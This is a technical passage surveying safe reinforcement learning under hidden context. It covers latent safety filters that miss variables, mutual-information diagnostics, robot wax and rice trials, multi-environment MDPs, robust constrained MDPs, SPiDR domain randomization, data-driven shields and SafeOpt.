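In a classical controller, an engineer chooses in advance which variables to track, such as temperature. An estimator such as a Kalman filter then estimates the temperature and a range of error. When the readings are poor, the range widens and the controller can stay farther from the temperature limit. A learned world model has no such list of variables. Training shapes its latent state mainly to reconstruct and predict observations, so if temperature hardly affects the images, the latent state may not include it. The model then has no error range for temperature, and a filter that relies on the latent state can be wrong with high confidence.

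Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that a world model can predict its latent state without error and still classify an increasingly unsafe system as safe. Their example has two variables and an encoder that keeps only the first. The second variable grows exponentially and makes the system less and less safe, but it never affects the first. A safe run and an unsafe one can therefore produce identical latent states and actions, so no monitor that uses only these can distinguish them. *When World Models Lie* corrects safety estimates using the world model's observed prediction errors, but this system produces no such errors.

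The second example is a cart that balances a pole on a track of limited length. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and its rate of change but drops the cart's position. In two simulated runs, the latent states were identical throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.

A missing variable is less dangerous if it settles by itself, because a fixed margin can then cover its effect. In one of the numerical examples, the filter calculates 0.5 units of safety and the missing variable can remove at most 0.4, so at least 0.1 remains. If the variable settles more slowly, it can remove more than 0.5, making the system unsafe while the filter still calculates 0.5. Engineers can calculate this margin only after they know the variable exists.

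### Mutual information between observation and safety

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. Let $Y$ be the safety label (safe or unsafe) and $X$ the observation. Then

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and $H(Y\mid X)$ the average uncertainty left after it. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

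Calculating this share requires the true probability $P$ of each label given the observation, which nobody knows. Kim and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use its estimated probabilities $Q$ instead:

$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(P,Q)+D(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ H(Y)-H(P,Q).$$

The cross-entropy $H(P,Q)$ is the classifier's average logarithmic loss, which can be estimated from labeled examples. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the part of that loss due to the classifier's own errors. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound on the mutual information. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that the bound is exact when $Q$ equals $P$. A low bound can therefore mean that the observation contains little information or that the classifier failed to extract it.

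The table gives the results for the wax task and for the simulated vehicle.

| Task | Observation | Share of uncertainty removed | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | Color | 0.221 | 0.870 |
| Wax | Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Wax | Both | 0.853 | 0.979 |
| Simulated vehicle | Color | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Simulated vehicle | Infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Simulated vehicle | Both | 0.903 | 0.981 |

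In the wax task, accuracy is 87% with the color camera and 97% with the infrared camera. These figures understate the gap between the cameras because a classifier can score well by guessing the more common label. On the icy road, a driver who always guesses "dry" is right on 90% of trips without learning anything about the road. A driver who follows the brake test from the previous section is right on 93.5%, only 3.5 points more, even though the test removes 46% of the uncertainty about ice. *Balanced accuracy*, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, partly corrects this distortion. For the simulated vehicle, it lowers the color camera's score from 0.864 to 0.738, but the infrared camera's only from 0.982 to 0.966.

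The estimates are rough. In the wax task, a recording counts as a failure when the wax is too bright in the infrared image. The infrared image therefore almost determines the label by definition, so its true share should be close to 1, but the classifier's estimate was only 0.801. In the simulation, adding color to infrared lowered the estimate from 0.909 to 0.903, although extra data cannot reduce the true information. The wax figures also come from only four test recordings. Small differences between estimates are therefore not informative, though a difference as large as that between 0.221 and 0.801 still is.

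A high share does not guarantee safety in every context. Suppose a camera recognizes nine icy roads in ten and never mistakes a dry road for ice, but the tenth has black ice that looks exactly like dry asphalt. With ice on 10% of trips, the camera removes 83% of the uncertainty, slightly more than the infrared camera's estimated share in the wax task. However, the camera does not help the driver on black ice.

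A low share for single images may also understate what a robot with memory could infer. A photograph may not show how hot the wax is, but the robot could roughly estimate it from how long the pan has been on the hot plate. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), which studies models that predict the next computer screen, shows how to measure the value of memory. Even with the best possible predictions, leaving out the history adds logarithmic loss equal to the mutual information between the history and the next screen, given the current screen and action.

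### The wax trials

To test whether the gap matters in practice, Kim and colleagues gave the robot a default policy of holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The filter was meant to intervene by lifting the pan before the wax overheated. The researchers ran 20 trials with each of three filters. The last column gives the mean and standard deviation of the wax's brightness in the infrared image when the filter intervened. Higher values mean hotter wax, and the limit is 0.75.

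| Sensors in training | Sensors in use | Pan lifted (95% confidence interval) | Brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Color | 3 of 20 (4–39%) | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Color and infrared | Color and infrared | 20 of 20 (80–100%) | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Color and infrared | Color | 20 of 20 (80–100%) | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The camera-only filter failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials, while the filter with infrared lifted it in every trial. On average, the camera-only filter intervened earlier than the one with infrared, but its fallback action usually left the pan on the hot plate. It had not learned that lifting the pan would help.

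The third filter received only color images, but during training its world model had to reconstruct both the color and the infrared image from them. Without an infrared camera, the robot still lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though earlier and at more variable temperatures than with the filter that received infrared. The encoder's output removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the label, about as little as the camera-only filter's did. Training cannot add information to a color image, so this is expected. But training with infrared can teach a model what actions do. Lifting the pan reduces the risk at any temperature, so a robot can learn this response without knowing how hot the wax is. Kim and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they could not determine whether the benefit came from better latent states or better forecasts.

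The third filter also shows a limit of the diagnostic. Shares of 0.22 and 0.15 corresponded to lift rates of 15% and 100%, respectively, so the share did not predict whether a robot would respond correctly. It predicted timing better, which varied more for both filters without infrared.

Whether this kind of training helps depends on what the remaining sensors pick up. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in stiffness. They tested how well a linear formula could recover the stiffness from the latent state, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model that received only images but had to predict touch during training scored 0.43. A model that received touch readings but did not have to predict them scored about 0. But on recordings from real robots,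 predicting force during training did not make the current force recoverable from images alone. A plausible reason is that stiffness slightly changes how an object moves in the simulation, while the small grayscale images of the real robots may have contained too little trace of the force.

Even when a quantity is recoverable, the model may use it wrongly. In one of Tan and colleagues' models, the latent state revealed an object's drag almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide farther.

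How a learner uses the extra information also matters. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained simulated robots with information they would lack in use, such as the simulator's exact state. Copying a teacher that had this information worked badly, because the teacher's choices depended on things the student could not observe. *PIGDreamer* instead gave the information to the parts of the system that evaluate actions during training, and adjusted the student's latent state to resemble one built with that information. This method came close to zero safety cost on the paper's main benchmark, although in some tasks the extra information brought no improvement.

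### The rice trials

In the second experiment, a policy tilted a bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Tilting was unsafe only when the bottle was filled. One system had only a color camera, and the other also had a touch sensor. Before each stretch of motion, the filter predicted the probability of a spill and stopped the robot if that probability reached a threshold.

The system with touch correctly forecast 98.5% of the recorded test sequences, and the system without it 98.2%. They disagreed on only about 1% of the sequences, but in those cases the system with touch was right three times as often as the other.

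Kim and colleagues set the thresholds by conformal prediction, using 50 recorded spills and aiming to accept at most 12% of the motions that would cause a spill. Each system's threshold was the sixth-lowest spill probability its model had predicted for those spills, which was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 with the camera alone. The camera-only model had given many real spills a low probability, so its filter had to stop the robot even when the predicted probability of a spill was only 2%.

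| Bottle | Camera only: poured (95% interval) | Camera and touch: poured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Filled (50 trials per system) | 14% (6–27%) | 14% (6–27%) |
| Empty (50 trials per system) | 18% (9–32%) | 60% (45–73%) |

Each system spilled rice in 7 of 50 filled trials, one more than the 12% target implies. Calibration thus made both systems about equally safe, but the camera-only filter achieved this by stopping nearly every pour. Its false admission rate was 0.14 and its false refusal rate was 0.82. Their sum, 0.96, is barely below the 1 expected from deciding at random whether to pour. With touch, the sum was 0.54. If these rates are accurate, the theorem implies a total variation distance of at least 0.46 between what the system with touch observes when the bottle is full and when it is empty.

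These experiments are large enough to show big effects. The confidence intervals do not overlap for either lifting the pan or pouring the empty bottle, so chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain either difference. But fifty trials are too few to show whether the true spill rate is above or below 12%, and two tasks are too few to establish how large the information share must be for safe operation. The intervals also cover only variation between trials. Each wax result comes from a single trained filter, which Kim and colleagues chose as the best of several saved versions, and retraining might give a different lift rate. They also picked tasks in which they could control what the sensors revealed, and they expect gaps to be harder to find in more complex settings.

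### When the encoder drops what the sensor shows

A low information share can have two causes. If the sensor does not register the danger, the robot needs another sensor. If the encoder discards a danger that is visible in the image, a second encoder working from the same images may be enough. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a compressed state can lack the information needed to predict a hazard even if it retains enough to reconstruct images or earn a good average reward.

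*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this repair in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball past walls and a block, and the filter makes the ball brake if an action looks unsafe. The block is visible in the camera images, but its position changes from run to run. To find out whether the latent state retained the block's position, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter on an ordinary world model gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. A filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, answered correctly for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

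When both filters were calibrated to accept 2% of unsafe actions, the ordinary filter refused 30% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refused 16%. Adding safety labels to the training of the world model itself did not help, as the filter still refused 32% of safe actions.

The ordinary filter also met the 2% target, but this was misleading because it accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder. Its average stayed low because most unsafe actions involved the fixed walls, which it could avoid using the ball's position. When the planner ran with the separate-encoder filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, compared with 39% with the ordinary filter, but it also hit a wall in 6% of runs, compared with 1%.

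## Policies that must be safe in every possible context

A learner whose sensors don't reveal the danger can still be safe if its policy is safe in every context it could face. Driving slowly on every road is the simplest example, but a faster policy can also be safe if it responds to what the driver observes along the way. The designer of such a policy has to describe the contexts that could occur. The description may be a short list of exact models, a continuous range, a collection of simulators or a set of models estimated from data. This choice affects how hard the policy is to compute, how much reward it gives up, and what happens if the designer left out the real context.

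### A finite list of environments

Suppose the designer has a finite list of environments, each with a complete and exact model, and knows that one of them is real. Raskin and Sankur (2018), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a model for this case. It is a tuple

$$M=\big(Q,\,A,\,(\delta_e)_{e\in E}\big),$$

with states $Q$, actions $A$ and one transition function $\delta_e$ for each environment $e$ in the finite set $E$. The learner sees the state but not the environment, which stays the same throughout, and a single policy has to work in all of them. Raskin and Sankur give the example of a treatment guideline for two populations of patients that doctors cannot tell apart. The guideline may depend on how a patient has responded so far.

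The strictest safety requirement is that, in every environment on the list, the learner stays within a set of safe states with probability 1. This is the same as requiring safety on every possible run, because a possible run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability. The product of those probabilities is positive, so the probability of staying safe is below 1.

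Other goals don't have this property. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 52-card deck with one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, then must name the missing card. Waiting until 51 different cards have appeared wins with probability 1, even though it is possible that one of them never appears. A run like that is infinitely long and can have probability zero, whereas a crash always comes after a finite number of steps.

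For safety with probability 1, then, only the distinction between possible and impossible transitions matters. Chatterjee and colleagues build a short recursive algorithm on this. They call a transition *revealing* if at least one environment on the list rules it out. After observing a revealing transition $t$, the learner knows that the real environment belongs to a smaller set $K_t$. The algorithm has two steps:

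1. For each revealing transition, call the algorithm again on the smaller list $K_t$ to find out whether the state reached is safe. If it is, redirect the transition to an artificial state marked "win". Otherwise redirect it to one marked "lose".
2. Merge the environments into a single decision process, in which a next state is possible if any environment allows it. Delete every action that could lead to an unsafe state or to "lose", then every state that has no actions left, and repeat until nothing changes. The remaining states are safe.

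The merging loses nothing, because the only remaining transitions between ordinary states are possible in every environment, so observing one doesn't rule out any environment. Each call works on a shorter list of environments than the one before, and when only one environment is left, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

### A three-state example

One version of the icy road has three states: *untested*, *grip* (a brake test has shown full grip) and *crash*. In this version, the brake test never shows grip on ice.

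| Action | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | Same state | Same state |
| Test the brakes, from *untested* | *Grip* with probability 0.95, otherwise *untested* | *Untested* |
| Drive fast | Same state | *Crash* with probability 0.4, otherwise same state |

The move from *untested* to *grip* is revealing because it can happen only on a dry road. The algorithm then examines *grip* with only the dry road left on the list. A crash is impossible on a dry road, so the algorithm redirects the move to "win". A move to *crash* is also revealing, since it can happen only on ice, and the algorithm redirects it to "lose". In the merged process, driving fast from *untested* might lead to "lose", so the algorithm deletes that action and keeps the other two. The resulting policy is to test until the brakes grip and then drive fast. On ice, the driver only ever tests or drives slowly. No run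 can end in a crash, and on a dry road the driver needs 1.05 tests on average.

Suppose the test shows grip on ice once in a thousand times. The move to *grip* is then possible in both environments, so it no longer rules out ice, and the algorithm forbids all fast driving. A driver who tested once and went fast after a "grip" reading would crash on only 0.04% of icy trips, but under the requirement that risk is as unacceptable as a 40% one. The driver can also never go fast with the less reliable brake test of the earlier sections, no matter how many tests agree.

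The guarantee also depends on the list being complete. Suppose the road is covered in wet leaves, a condition missing from the list, and the brakes grip in half of all tests. A driver following the original policy tests until the brakes grip, which takes two tests on average, and then drives fast. On wet leaves, driving fast causes a crash on 20% of trips. The driver could learn that the list is wrong from an observation that no listed environment allows, but here the first such observation is the crash.

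### What a fixed context makes easier

The algorithm runs in time proportional to

$$|Q|^2\cdot|A|\cdot 2^{|E|}.$$

For a fixed number of environments, the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the model. But each added environment can double the work, so ten can multiply it by about a thousand and thirty by about a billion. Environments that allow the same transitions count as one, since the transition probabilities don't matter.

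The memory required grows only polynomially even for long lists, which places the problem in the class PSPACE. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) shows that the problem is also PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as any other in the class, so a fast algorithm for arbitrarily long lists is unlikely to exist. General partially observable models are harder still, because deciding whether they allow safety with probability 1 is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. For some long-run goals, such as eventually staying within a target set forever, no algorithm can decide every case for these general models, but the same question for a list of environments remains in PSPACE.

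The difference arises because the environment doesn't change. Van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges (2023) point out in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* that once the learner has ruled out an environment, it stays ruled out. In a general partially observable model, the hidden state can change, so the learner can lose knowledge it once had. Van der Vegt and colleagues also show that, even with a fixed environment, a policy for reaching a target may need memory exponential in the number of environments. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies lists of environments in which the learner can't fully see the state either.

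Most designers will accept some risk, which lets the learner use statistical evidence. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a deck that contains one duplicate card. A player who samples for long enough and then names the most frequent card can win with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but never exactly 1. Deciding whether a policy can come arbitrarily close to certain success in every environment is again PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. For two environments, Raskin and Sankur show that a memory of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)/\eta^2$ is enough for a failure rate of $\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the smallest nonzero difference between the two environments' transition probabilities. The limit on repeated brake tests contains the same square.

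A fixed threshold, such as 95% safety in every environment, is harder to handle. Raskin and Sankur prove that this problem is NP-hard even with two environments, so an efficient exact method is unlikely. The best policy may also need to choose actions at random. If one action succeeds only in the first environment and another only in the second, choosing each with equal probability succeeds half the time in both environments, while either action alone always fails in one.

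Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, give an algorithm that approximates the best achievable threshold in exponential memory, down from the double exponential memory of earlier methods. They also prove that the best success probability a policy can guarantee in every environment equals

$$\inf_{b}\ \sup_{\pi}\ \sum_{e\in E} b(e)\,\Pr\nolimits_e^{\pi}(\text{success}),$$

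where $b$ ranges over all possible prior distributions on the environments. A designer can therefore find what is achievable in every context by solving the average problem for the least favorable prior.

### A continuous range of contexts

Friction and load vary continuously, so a short list can't cover them. A *robust constrained Markov decision process* replaces the list with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition models:

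$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,P}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}V_c^{\pi,P}\le \xi .$$

The learner maximizes reward under the model in the set that gives the lowest reward, and keeps cost within the limit under the model that gives the highest cost. The limit therefore holds for every $P$ in the set, and so in each context the set contains.

A common choice for $\mathcal P$ starts from a nominal model, which is a best guess such as a simulator. For each state and action, the set contains every next-state distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the nominal one. The worst distribution can then be chosen separately for each state and action. Sets that allow this are called *$(s,a)$-rectangular*, and they are convenient because the worst case can be computed backward, one step at a time. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) note in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for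 Robust CMDP* that without some form of rectangularity, finding the best policy is NP-hard even with no cost limit.

This convenience makes the policy more cautious than the hidden context requires. Suppose a truck must descend a steep hill and then cross a windy bridge. Fully loaded, it has a 4% risk of an accident on the hill and none on the bridge. Empty, it has no risk on the hill and 4% on the bridge. Loads in between have a lower total risk, so the trip's risk is at most 4% whatever the truck carries. But a rectangular set lets the adversary fill the truck for the hill and empty it for the bridge, which raises the risk to $1-0.96^2$, or 7.8%. With a 5% limit, a robust planner would reject the trip even though it meets the limit with any load.

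Rectangular sets also make tests useless, because they treat the uncertainty as independent at every step. Even after a brake test has shown grip, the adversary can choose ice for the next step. Raskin and Sankur object that this approach ignores what the learner has observed, so its guarantees tend to be too pessimistic.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers several compromises, including "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how often the model may depart from the nominal one. Even among rectangular sets, the difficulty of finding a solution depends on how distance is measured. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) studies problems without a cost limit. If the set bounds either the total absolute change in the probabilities ($L_1$) or the largest single change ($L_\infty$), a solution can be found in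 a polynomial number of arithmetic steps, with a bound that doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Asadi proves hardness results for other whole-number values of $p$.

When there is a cost limit, the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost, so the standard approach of subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward can fail to find the best policy. Ganguly and Ghosh show that the learner may also need to remember the costs it has already incurred, even when the set is rectangular. Their example replaces the cost limit with a required total of at least one safety point. The learner passes through one of two states with equal probability. The first gives one unit of reward and the second gives one safety point. Both lead to a final state, where the learner chooses between another unit of reward and another safety point.

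A learner that remembers its route takes whichever it lacks in the final state, the safety point or the reward, so it always finishes with one of each. Now suppose that it can't remember the route, and that the real chance of each route may be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the worst case for safety, it has received a safety point only 40% of the time, so it must choose safety in the final state with probability at least 0.6. In the worst case for reward, it has received the first reward only 40% of the time and adds at most 0.4 in the final state, so it can guarantee a reward of only 0.8. If there is no uncertainty about the odds, the two worst cases are the same and the learner loses no reward.

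Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add the remaining safety budget to the state. Their algorithm draws a fixed number of samples for every state and action from a simulator that can start anywhere, estimates the nominal model and builds the uncertainty set around it. It then works backward from the last step, choosing the best action for each combination of state and budget. To come within $\varepsilon$ of both the best reward and the safety limit, it needs on the order of

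$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the run takes 32 times as many. By their account, earlier methods with proven convergence needed at least $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples, so that halving $\varepsilon$ took 256 times as many. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) needs samples on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$, but its result keeps an error that depends on the size of the uncertainty set and doesn't shrink with more data.

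The samples can be used to estimate the nominal model, but not how far the real dynamics are from it, so the designer has to choose the radius $\rho$. If the radius is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the real next-state distributions lie outside the set by a total variation distance of at most $\kappa$. At each step, the run then has a probability of at most $\kappa$ of departing from the behavior the guarantee covers, after which it may incur the maximum cost of 1 in every remaining step. Over $H$ steps, the expected cost can therefore exceed the limit by at most $\kappa H(H-1)/2$. With $H = 100$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, this bound is nearly 5, so a small error in the radius can matter a great deal in a long task.

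### Domain randomization

Robust methods have to search for the worst model, which is difficult for a complicated robot. Most roboticists instead use *domain randomization*. They train a policy in many simulated versions of the world, with different friction, mass or motor strength, then run it on the real robot without further training.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can work well for reward. The paper models training as drawing a hidden environment at random for each episode, and assumes that the real world is one of the simulated environments. A policy with memory can then identify its environment and adapt. With finitely many environments that differ clearly from one another, the optimal policy for the random mixture loses at most on the order of $\log^3 H$ in reward over $H$ real steps, compared with a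 policy designed for the real environment. Without a clear difference, the loss is on the order of $\sqrt H$, up to logarithmic factors. In both cases, the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer.

These results don't cover safety. They also assume the robot can get from any state to any other in limited time, which rules out permanent damage. Without that assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that the loss can grow in proportion to $H$, the worst rate possible.

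A designer can add a cost limit to domain randomization by requiring the expected cost, averaged over the simulated environments, to stay below $d$. But the real robot operates in only one environment, and the cost there can be high even when the average is low, as it was on the icy road.

Training can also select an unsafe policy when all the simulators agree but are slightly wrong. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot moves from a starting state to one of two other states and stays there. One gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. In every simulator, a bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and a cautious one with probability 0.50. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher. If the safety limit allows a probability of up to 0.55, training selects the bold action because it earns more reward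 and appears safe. On the real robot, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.60, so only the cautious action is safe. Planning for the worst simulator wouldn't help either, because the simulators are identical.

### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

As and colleagues address this by adding a penalty to the simulated cost, large enough to cover the difference between simulation and reality. Let $p^\star$ be the real dynamics and $\hat p_\xi$ those of a simulator with parameters $\xi$. Let $C_p(\pi)$ be the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $p$, and let $V$ be the real future cost of following $\pi$ from a given state. The derivation starts from an exact identity:

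$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)-C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\mathbb E_{s'\sim p^\star}V(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p_\xi}V(s')\Big].$$

The outer average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in the simulator. For each state and action, the identity includes the difference between the future cost from the next state the robot would reach in reality and the future cost from the next state it reaches in the simulator. These one-step differences, discounted by $\gamma$, add up to the whole gap in cost.

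The next step bounds each difference. Suppose $V$ changes by at most $L_C$ per unit of distance between states. Then the bracket is at most $L_C\,D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)$. Here $D_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging over the simulators gives the bound:

$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\,D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\Big].$$

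If the right-hand side is at most $d$, the real cost is too. Training still averages over simulators, but the result holds for any single real system if the penalty covers that system's distance from the simulators. It can therefore serve as a per-context guarantee, even for a system that no simulator matches. However, the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which equals 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, magnifies small errors.

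Nobody can calculate the distance to a real system that nobody has observed. SPiDR uses the disagreement among simulators instead. At each step, $n$ simulators with different parameters predict the next state, and the algorithm adds the variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state, to the cost:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \mathrm{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

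The rest of the training can stay the same. For a pole balancing on a cart, the variance was highest near the upright position, where small differences in the physics have large effects.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five real trials per policy, and on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, with ten. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the legged robot had to follow speed commands without bending its joints too far. On both machines, ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR met it in both. The car also did better at its task with SPiDR, because policies from ordinary domain randomization drove too fast and often overshot the target. On the legged robot, the two methods earned similar rewards.

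SPiDR completed all its trials on the legged robot without a fall. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 points) and fell in the rest. The comparison is weak evidence about robust methods in general, because the researchers trained RAMU in a single nominal simulator without randomized physics, which they suggest is the main reason it fell.

In six simulated tasks whose physics differed between training and testing, SPiDR met the cost limit every time, but ordinary domain randomization did not. In one of these tasks, a car was trained in a simple model without tire forces and tested in a model that had them, and only SPiDR stayed within the limit. On three tasks where the researchers varied the number of simulators, using eight or more kept costs within the limit, and training took only slightly longer with up to 32.

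Two simpler remedies failed. For the simulated race car, widening the range of throttle strengths in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make domain randomization safe. On the real car, training with a lower cost limit reduced the cost, but not enough. Even with a limit of zero in simulation, the car exceeded the real limit, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the zero limit. A lower limit also adds the same extra caution everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is concentrated where the simulators' predictions differ.

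The proof that disagreement among simulators can stand in for their distance from reality assumes that reality is close to the simulators' average. Any remaining mismatch leaves an error term that adding simulators can't remove. SPiDR is therefore most likely to fail where every simulator omits the same piece of physics, because the simulators then agree and the penalty is small. If the simulators are noisy, the variance used to measure disagreement also includes ordinary randomness, so SPiDR may penalize actions whose outcomes are unpredictable but well understood.

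The designer also has to choose $\lambda$. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. If the first value is large enough, the first real run is safe, but the safety of later runs depends on real measurements as well as simulation.

### Shields built from data

The set of possible models can also come from measurements. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use samples to estimate an interval for each transition probability, then build a shield that is safe for every model within those intervals. Earlier shields of this kind needed the exact probabilities.

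The shield limits the probability of ever violating a safety rule to $p$. It first computes a function $\beta$, which bounds the probability of a violation from each state if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst in the set $\mathcal P$. At a violation, $\beta$ is 1, and elsewhere it satisfies

$$\beta(s)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(s')\big].$$

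During operation, the agent carries a *violation budget* $y$, which starts at $p$. With each action $a$, it assigns a budget $v_a(s')$ to every possible next state, never less than $\beta(s')$. The shield allows a choice of actions, which may be random, only if

$$\mathbb E_{a}\Big[\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\big[v_a(s')\big]\Big]\le y .$$

The expected budget therefore never rises above $p$, even in the worst case. Since every violation requires a budget of 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed $p$.

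If $\beta$ is the smallest function satisfying its inequality, the shield also allows every policy that keeps the violation probability within $p$ for every model in the set. The agent can follow such a policy by setting each budget equal to the policy's own worst-case violation probability from the next state onward, and these budgets pass the test. For a larger $\beta$, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the loss in reward.

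More data narrows the intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive. Suppose the limit is a 5% chance of a crash, and a driver on one unchanging road has driven fast 10 times without crashing. The method's 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the crash probability is 0 to 31%. The shield then allows fast driving on a random 16% of trips, since $0.16\times0.31$ is about 0.05. After 72 trips without a crash, the upper end falls below 5% and the driver may always go fast.

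A larger model needs more data, because all its intervals must be right at once. If each of the $\psi$ intervals is wrong with probability at most $\tau$, the guarantee holds with confidence $1-\psi\tau$. With 1,000 intervals and an overall confidence of 95%, the driver would need 207 crash-free trips instead of 72. Samples also can't prove that an unobserved transition is impossible. The designer has to know which transitions can occur, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

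Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six small simulated tasks, including video streaming, a grid with bombs and versions of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Their shields met the safety limit wherever they could build one. With few samples, rewards were low, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were too wide for any shield to meet the limit. With more samples, rewards approached those of a shield built from the exact probabilities. Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often earned more, but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Each measured safety rate comes from three runs of only 15 test episodes each, so it is a rough check on the proof.

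The proof assumes that the samples and the later operation come from the same decision process, which may not be true when the context is hidden. If all the samples come from dry roads, the intervals will exclude the crash rate on ice. If the samples mix dry and icy trips in the usual proportions, the result is just as unsafe. After 10,000 fast trips with a 4% crash rate, the interval runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%, so the shield always allows fast driving, even on ice. More mixed data makes the shield less safe on ice because it narrows the interval around the average crash rate.

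To protect the driver on ice, the designer has to sample each road condition separately and include all of them in the set. The shield then allows fast driving on only a random eighth of trips, the share calculated earlier for a 40% crash risk. More samples can't raise that share, because the danger on ice is real, not a result of limited data. To go fast more often, the driver has to learn something about the road on the current trip.

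## Testing to identify the context before acting

If a hidden context lasts long enough, a learner can test for it before doing anything risky. Baumann and Schön built an algorithm for robots on this idea. It first tries to recognize the context from an observation, such as a camera image of the load. If the result is too uncertain, the robot makes a test run with its safe starting policy. Once the algorithm has settled on a context, it uses SafeOpt to search for a better policy in that context, trying only settings it can certify as safe.

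### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

SafeOpt tunes a machine by trying one setting at a time. In the basic version, an unknown function $f(a)$ measures how well setting $a$ works, and a setting is safe if $f(a)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The algorithm starts from a set $S_0$ of settings known to be safe, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of $f$.

It judges untried settings by Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts a function from measurements at similar points and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. After $t$ trials with results $y_t$, the prediction and its variance are

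$$\mu_t(a)=k_t(a)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}y_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2(a)=k(a,a)-k_t(a)^{\top}(K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}k_t(a).$$

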